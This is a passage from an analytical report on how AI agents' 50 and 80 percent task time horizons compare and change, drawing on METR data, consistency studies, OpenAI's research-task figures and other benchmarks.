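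*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) repeated the test on a small set of 29 school mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got them wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, and got them right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts when it chose words partly at random, with an average success rate of 23.5 percent per attempt. According to the paper, short training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, but longer training can add modest gains in reasoning in models with room to improve.

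These results don't carry over easily to METR's tasks. A school mathematics problem takes a few lines of working, while an agent may need dozens of correct steps to finish a task of several hours. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It would finish the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so a pass@64 test would almost certainly score the task as impossible for it. If training raises the success rate on each step to 98 percent, the agent finishes 36 percent of the time. It would appear to have gained a new ability on the time horizon chart, even though training taught it no new step. For long tasks, an improvement in consistency at each step can also be an improvement in peak ability on the whole task.

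### Repeated attempts by newer agents

Studies that run recent agents many times on the same task disagree about how much consistency has improved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested successive models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and TauBench, which simulates customer service. According to the researchers' summary, *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, they ran each task five times with reworded instructions and also introduced faults into the agents' tools. Accuracy rose substantially over 18 months, but reliability rose only modestly, and the three major providers' models clustered together. Princeton's tracker for this work shows a substantial gap for every model between pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k runs succeed). It also shows that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in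 a different order.

That period covers the rise of reasoning models, so the finding counts against any claim that reasoning training made agents dependable. It is weaker evidence that consistency did not change, because "reliability" in the study also includes resistance to faults and well-calibrated confidence. Rewording the instructions also tests something different from METR's identical restarts, since an agent could give the same result every time for one wording and a different result for another.

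Newer models look better on a test of business workflows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 tasks. The table shows four models for which the paper reports both measures.

| Model | At least one success in 20 (pass@20) | Twenty successes in 20 (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
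| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but rarely solved them every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fifth on single attempts, with 58.3 percent, but second on pass^20 (success on all twenty attempts), with 46.9 percent, behind Claude Opus 5 with 47.5 percent. Astra's pass^20 was about four fifths of its single-attempt rate. GPT-5.2, also an OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded on 46.3 percent of single attempts, and its pass^20 was only about a quarter of that figure. Astra therefore led GPT-5.2 by 12 points on single attempts and by 35 points on pass^20.

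This is the clearest sign in these studies that consistency can improve faster than average success. It doesn't show that reasoning training started the improvement, because GPT-5.2 is also a reasoning model and was quite erratic on these tasks. It solved 44 of them in all 20 runs and 77 in none, leaving 386 with mixed results. But in most sets of runs on METR's tasks, every run had the same result. Twenty runs give an agent more chances to fail than METR's six, but some of the difference probably comes from the kind of work.

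*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) also found that consistency depended on the type of task. It gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks, which it sorted into go, divert and stop tasks. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on the stop tasks, where its pass^3 equalled its pass@3. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the stop tasks and steadier on the go tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. On the divert tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task, and their failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so repeating those tasks would have helped very little.

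### More consistent, or a higher peak

Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon in METR's data grew far more than the 80 percent one. The gap widened because agents became more consistent on long tasks, not because they had more lucky one-off successes. Opus 4.6 succeeded nearly every time on the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had solved at most half the time.

The evidence fits a mixed account. Newer agents repeat their successes more often on tasks within their reach, while their reach remains uneven across tasks of the same length. The evidence for better repetition is moderate, resting mainly on one business benchmark and on Zhao's run agreement. The case for reasoning training as the cause is weaker, since several other things changed at the same time:

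- **Agent software.** METR chooses a scaffold for each model, for example its own or a company's coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. A scaffold that makes the agent test its work before submitting would cut run-to-run variation without any change in the model.
- **Spending per attempt.** Reasoning models produce far more text before they answer. An agent that can recognise a failure and has room for three independent tries turns a 50 percent chance into 87.5 percent (arithmetic). METR limits the tokens (pieces of text) and time for each run and checks afterwards whether the token budget was enough, but the budgets were not equal across the years.
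- **The task suite.** METR moved to TH1.1, where gap ratios are usually higher.
- **The underlying models.** Companies also changed the data, size and general training of their models between generations. A more capable base model might be steadier without any reinforcement learning.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could train one copy of a base model with reinforcement learning but not another, then run both 20 times on the same agent tasks with the same scaffold and budget. Comparing pass@20 and pass^20 at each task length would show whether the training extended what the agent can do or made it more consistent at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues did the first half of this for mathematics, and METR's public tasks would be enough to begin the second.

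## The gap on real research work and on other test sets

All the gap ratios so far come from METR's tasks, which programs can grade. Lee points out that tasks in benchmarks like METR's are well defined and self-contained, while workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, and their goals may shift. The gap could therefore behave differently on workplace tasks. AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research that allow a rough check.

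### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents succeed at the work the company's researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures come from ordinary work sessions, so nobody timed a person on the same task, and usually no test suite graded the result. OpenAI described the first version of its method in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title. An AI agent reviewed the sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The human time was an estimate. OpenAI also excluded chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

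The method changed somewhat for November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the new success rates cover tasks that agents finished without human intervention. That is a demanding standard, because OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. Agents needed more steering as tasks got more complex, so counting assisted successes would probably raise success rates most on long tasks and flatten the curve.

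Two success rates are just enough to draw a success curve. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2 hours 50 minutes and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is about 5 hours 40 minutes. These are one doubling apart, so the slope per doubling is the difference between the two log-odds. In March the log-odds were −1.21 and −1.90, a slope of 0.69. In October they were −0.16 and −0.62, a slope of 0.46. The gap ratio is 2^(ln 4 ÷ slope), which gives about 4 for March and about 8 for October.

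| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope (arithmetic) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50 percent horizon (arithmetic) | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80 percent horizon (arithmetic) | 13 min | 16 min |
| Gap ratio (arithmetic) | 4.0 | 8.1 |

By this calculation, the gap doubled in seven months. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's suite since 2023, while the 80 percent horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about 19 months.

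Rounding can't explain the change. Even if the true percentages differed from the published ones by up to half a point, the ratio would be between 3.5 and 4.7 in March and between 6.8 and 10 in October. Sampling error is a bigger worry. With only 50 sessions in each band, the fall of 0.23 in the slope would have a standard error of about 0.68, so it could easily be due to chance. Each band would need about 1,600 independent sessions in each month for a fall of that size to stand out from sampling error (calculated for this report). OpenAI may well have that many sessions, but repeated sessions by the same researcher are not independent.

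### What the shorter tasks would change

The main weakness of the calculation is that it extrapolates far beyond the two bands. The 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes is three doublings below the middle of the shorter band, and in March even the 50 percent horizon was outside both bands. The lines for March and October also cross at about eight minutes. If they were right, agents in October would have been worse than agents in March at every task shorter than that, which is hard to believe. Either the straight line fails for short tasks or the tasks that researchers gave the agents had changed.

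The ratios could change substantially if a third band were added. For tasks of one to two hours, the line for March predicts 37 percent success and the line for October predicts 57 percent. If the real figure for March were 30 percent, a line fitted to all three bands would give a ratio of 6.2 instead of 4. If the real figure for October were 65 percent, the ratio would drop from 8.1 to 4.7. Errors of seven or eight points in this one band could therefore erase the widening.

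An outside estimate from the shorter tasks supports the October figure. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's research tasks at about 16 minutes after an adjustment that lengthens it, so the unadjusted horizon must be shorter. The 50 percent horizon in October is fairly well determined because it falls inside the two-to-four-hour band, and dividing it by 16 minutes or less gives a ratio of at least 8. If success on one-to-two-hour tasks had been 65 percent, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 34 minutes.

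No such check is available for March, so the evidence for a wide gap in October is better than the evidence for a narrower one in the spring. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the 50 percent horizon kept up its pace over those months, the gap widened.

### What researchers choose to hand over

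OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). METR's suite doesn't have this problem, because every model attempts the same tasks.

A change in what researchers delegate could widen the gap without any change in the agents. Researchers might once have made fiddly ten-minute fixes themselves, because explaining them took as long as doing them, and then begun delegating them when agents became cheap and familiar. The short tasks given to agents would then include more awkward ones, so success on short tasks could stay flat even if agents had improved, and the 80 percent horizon would not change. Researchers might also learn which long tasks agents do well and delegate only those, which would raise success on long tasks and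 lengthen the 50 percent horizon. Either habit would produce the pattern in the table.

Some tasks were probably impossible. Naam's adjustment allows for researchers who give ambiguous or unsolvable instructions and for faults in the tools that agents use. Such failures affect tasks of every length and flatten a success curve, as broken benchmark tasks do. If 10 percent of the tasks in each month were impossible, dividing the success rates by 0.9 lowers the ratio from 8.1 to 6.9 in October and from 4.0 to 3.9 in March (arithmetic), so most of the widening remains.

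Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that, across task lengths, agents succeeded on 79 percent of jobs monitoring a training run, 35 percent of training launches and 25 percent of coding jobs for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. A single 80 percent horizon for all this work therefore understates how well agents monitor training runs and overstates how well they write serving code. These differences also help explain why the pooled curve is so flat, because long monitoring jobs can be easier for an agent than short coding jobs.

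### Google's chart and Naam's argument

Google DeepMind published a very similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Naam reads an 80 percent horizon of about nine minutes from it. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is changing, and Naam gives no 50 percent horizon for comparison.

Naam uses benchmarks to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what agents can do at work, and that the discrepancy is growing. He starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, a five-point increase on the index corresponds to roughly one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. Extending that rule to the newest models gives horizons 33 times as long as the one on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too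 high by a factor of more than 100.

Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's, but both are extrapolations. The longest 80 percent horizon METR had measured by the spring was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times the OpenAI model's horizon before the multiple is applied, and 21 times the Google model's. Newer models would presumably score higher on METR's tasks, so the true multiples are probably larger than 12 and 21.

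Naam acknowledges that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had expected some discrepancy. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and he cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a large part of the factor of 12 comes from measuring human time differently, which need not affect the gap ratio.

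The claim about growth is harder to explain, since a constant difference in how time is measured can't slow a trend. In its 2025 study of other benchmarks, METR wrote that it did not know whether benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or in their rate of progress. Naam argues that the rates differ. OpenAI's figures support his view at 80 percent but much less at 50 percent, where the two-band calculation has the horizon doubling about every five months. Some of the slow progress he describes at work may therefore be a widening gap between the two thresholds, though the same doubts about delegation apply. The four months from June to October are also a short period for estimating any trend.

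### How much a 50 percent bar says about reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50 percent horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written when METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, he argued that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a chart of 50 percent success does not address. He considered talk of Mythos Preview having "broken" METR's chart a distraction, because the tasks leave plenty of headroom if a model has to succeed 80 percent of the time, and more at 95 percent.

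Marcus is right about the headroom at 80 percent, since only Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon had reached the ceiling of METR's tasks. His point about 95 percent is less settled. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, the 95 percent horizon is one-thirtieth of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have a 95 percent horizon of about half an hour. Nobody has measured a 95 percent horizon well, and he concludes that nobody knows whether the curves will continue at that level.

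But Marcus's argument is about how long the horizons are, and METR's answer is about how fast they grow. METR holds that the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar and that higher levels will probably follow. Marcus partly agrees, noting that the 80 percent chart has "the same general shape" with much lower performance. If the ratio between the two horizons is constant, both are right, because the 50 percent horizon greatly overstates what a user can rely on but still gives the correct doubling time for reliable work. A widening gap like the one in OpenAI's figures would support Marcus, because progress at 50 percent would then overstate progress at the levels he cares about.

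A 50 percent success rate can still be valuable to someone who checks the results. A reader replying to Marcus made this point, describing the same system as transformative for a researcher who discards the failures and a disaster for a company that sends its output straight to customers. OpenAI is an example of the first kind of user. Its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices, when agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. However, TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

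### Cyber tasks and other benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks are the main independent check on whether the 80 percent and 50 percent time horizons grow at about the same rate. The two horizons did in the institute's November 2025 estimate, but its February 2026 estimate covers only the 80 percent horizon, so it can't show whether the gap changed as growth sped up.

METR's 2025 study of other domains is much broader, but most of it can't be used to measure the gap. METR took nine existing benchmarks, from mathematics contests to computer use and video understanding, and estimated 50 percent horizons from published scores. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model. One number can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its original suite, and solved for the horizon.

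Under that assumption, every model on such a benchmark has an 80 percent horizon exactly five times shorter than its 50 percent horizon, so the method forces the two to double at the same rate. METR still wanted results on individual tasks for several benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether an agent can operate a computer or a website. Horizons on these two were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning. Results on individual tasks would be needed to find out whether agents are also less consistent at clicking through menus than at writing code.

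Assuming a slope of 0.6 can distort the 50 percent horizon as well. If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of a set of one-hour tasks, its 50 percent horizon is five hours with a slope of 0.6 but only 2 hours 36 minutes with a slope of 1.0. METR saw this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems on which the real slope is much steeper than 0.6. Because OpenAI's o4-mini had a high overall score, the assumption gave it a horizon that was much too long.

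METR could fit the slope for benchmarks that had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks. The fitted slopes fall into two groups.

| Benchmark | What the tasks are | How the slope changes in stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | Software and research | Steady |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Steady |
| Mock AIME | Mathematics contest problems | Steady |
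| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Weakens as scores approach the top |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Weakens as scores approach the top |

A steady slope means a constant gap, so LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME give modest outside support to what METR found on its own tasks. The human times for Mock AIME are partly a guess, because METR's researcher split the three hours allowed among the 15 questions by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. If the real factor is ten, every slope is about 40 percent too steep and every gap ratio is too small, but a steady slope would still be steady because the error is the same for every model.

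The slope fell on the other two benchmarks, which nominally means a wider gap, but METR doesn't accept that interpretation. The video results show why. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR's extrapolation puts its accuracy below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon would be around two minutes, so its gap ratio would be in the hundreds (arithmetic). That ratio is almost no evidence about consistency, because answering a question about a long film may take no more steps than answering one about a short clip, and a person with a video player can skip to the relevant scene.

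GPQA Diamond is a closer parallel to METR's recent difficulties. The time humans took on its questions predicted GPT-4 Turbo's success fairly well, but it was a poor predictor for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its remaining errors may come from odd questions or wrong answer keys, which can be as common among quick questions as among slow ones. METR suggested checking whether wrong labels explained the unusually flat curve of another strong model, o3-mini. Flawed tasks could also explain Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's suite, where failures on tasks under 15 minutes accounted for most of its unusual gap.

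All of these results predate the rise in the gap ratio in late 2025, so they aren't evidence for or against it. They also come from tasks whose answers a program can check, so they don't cover open-ended work like that in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.
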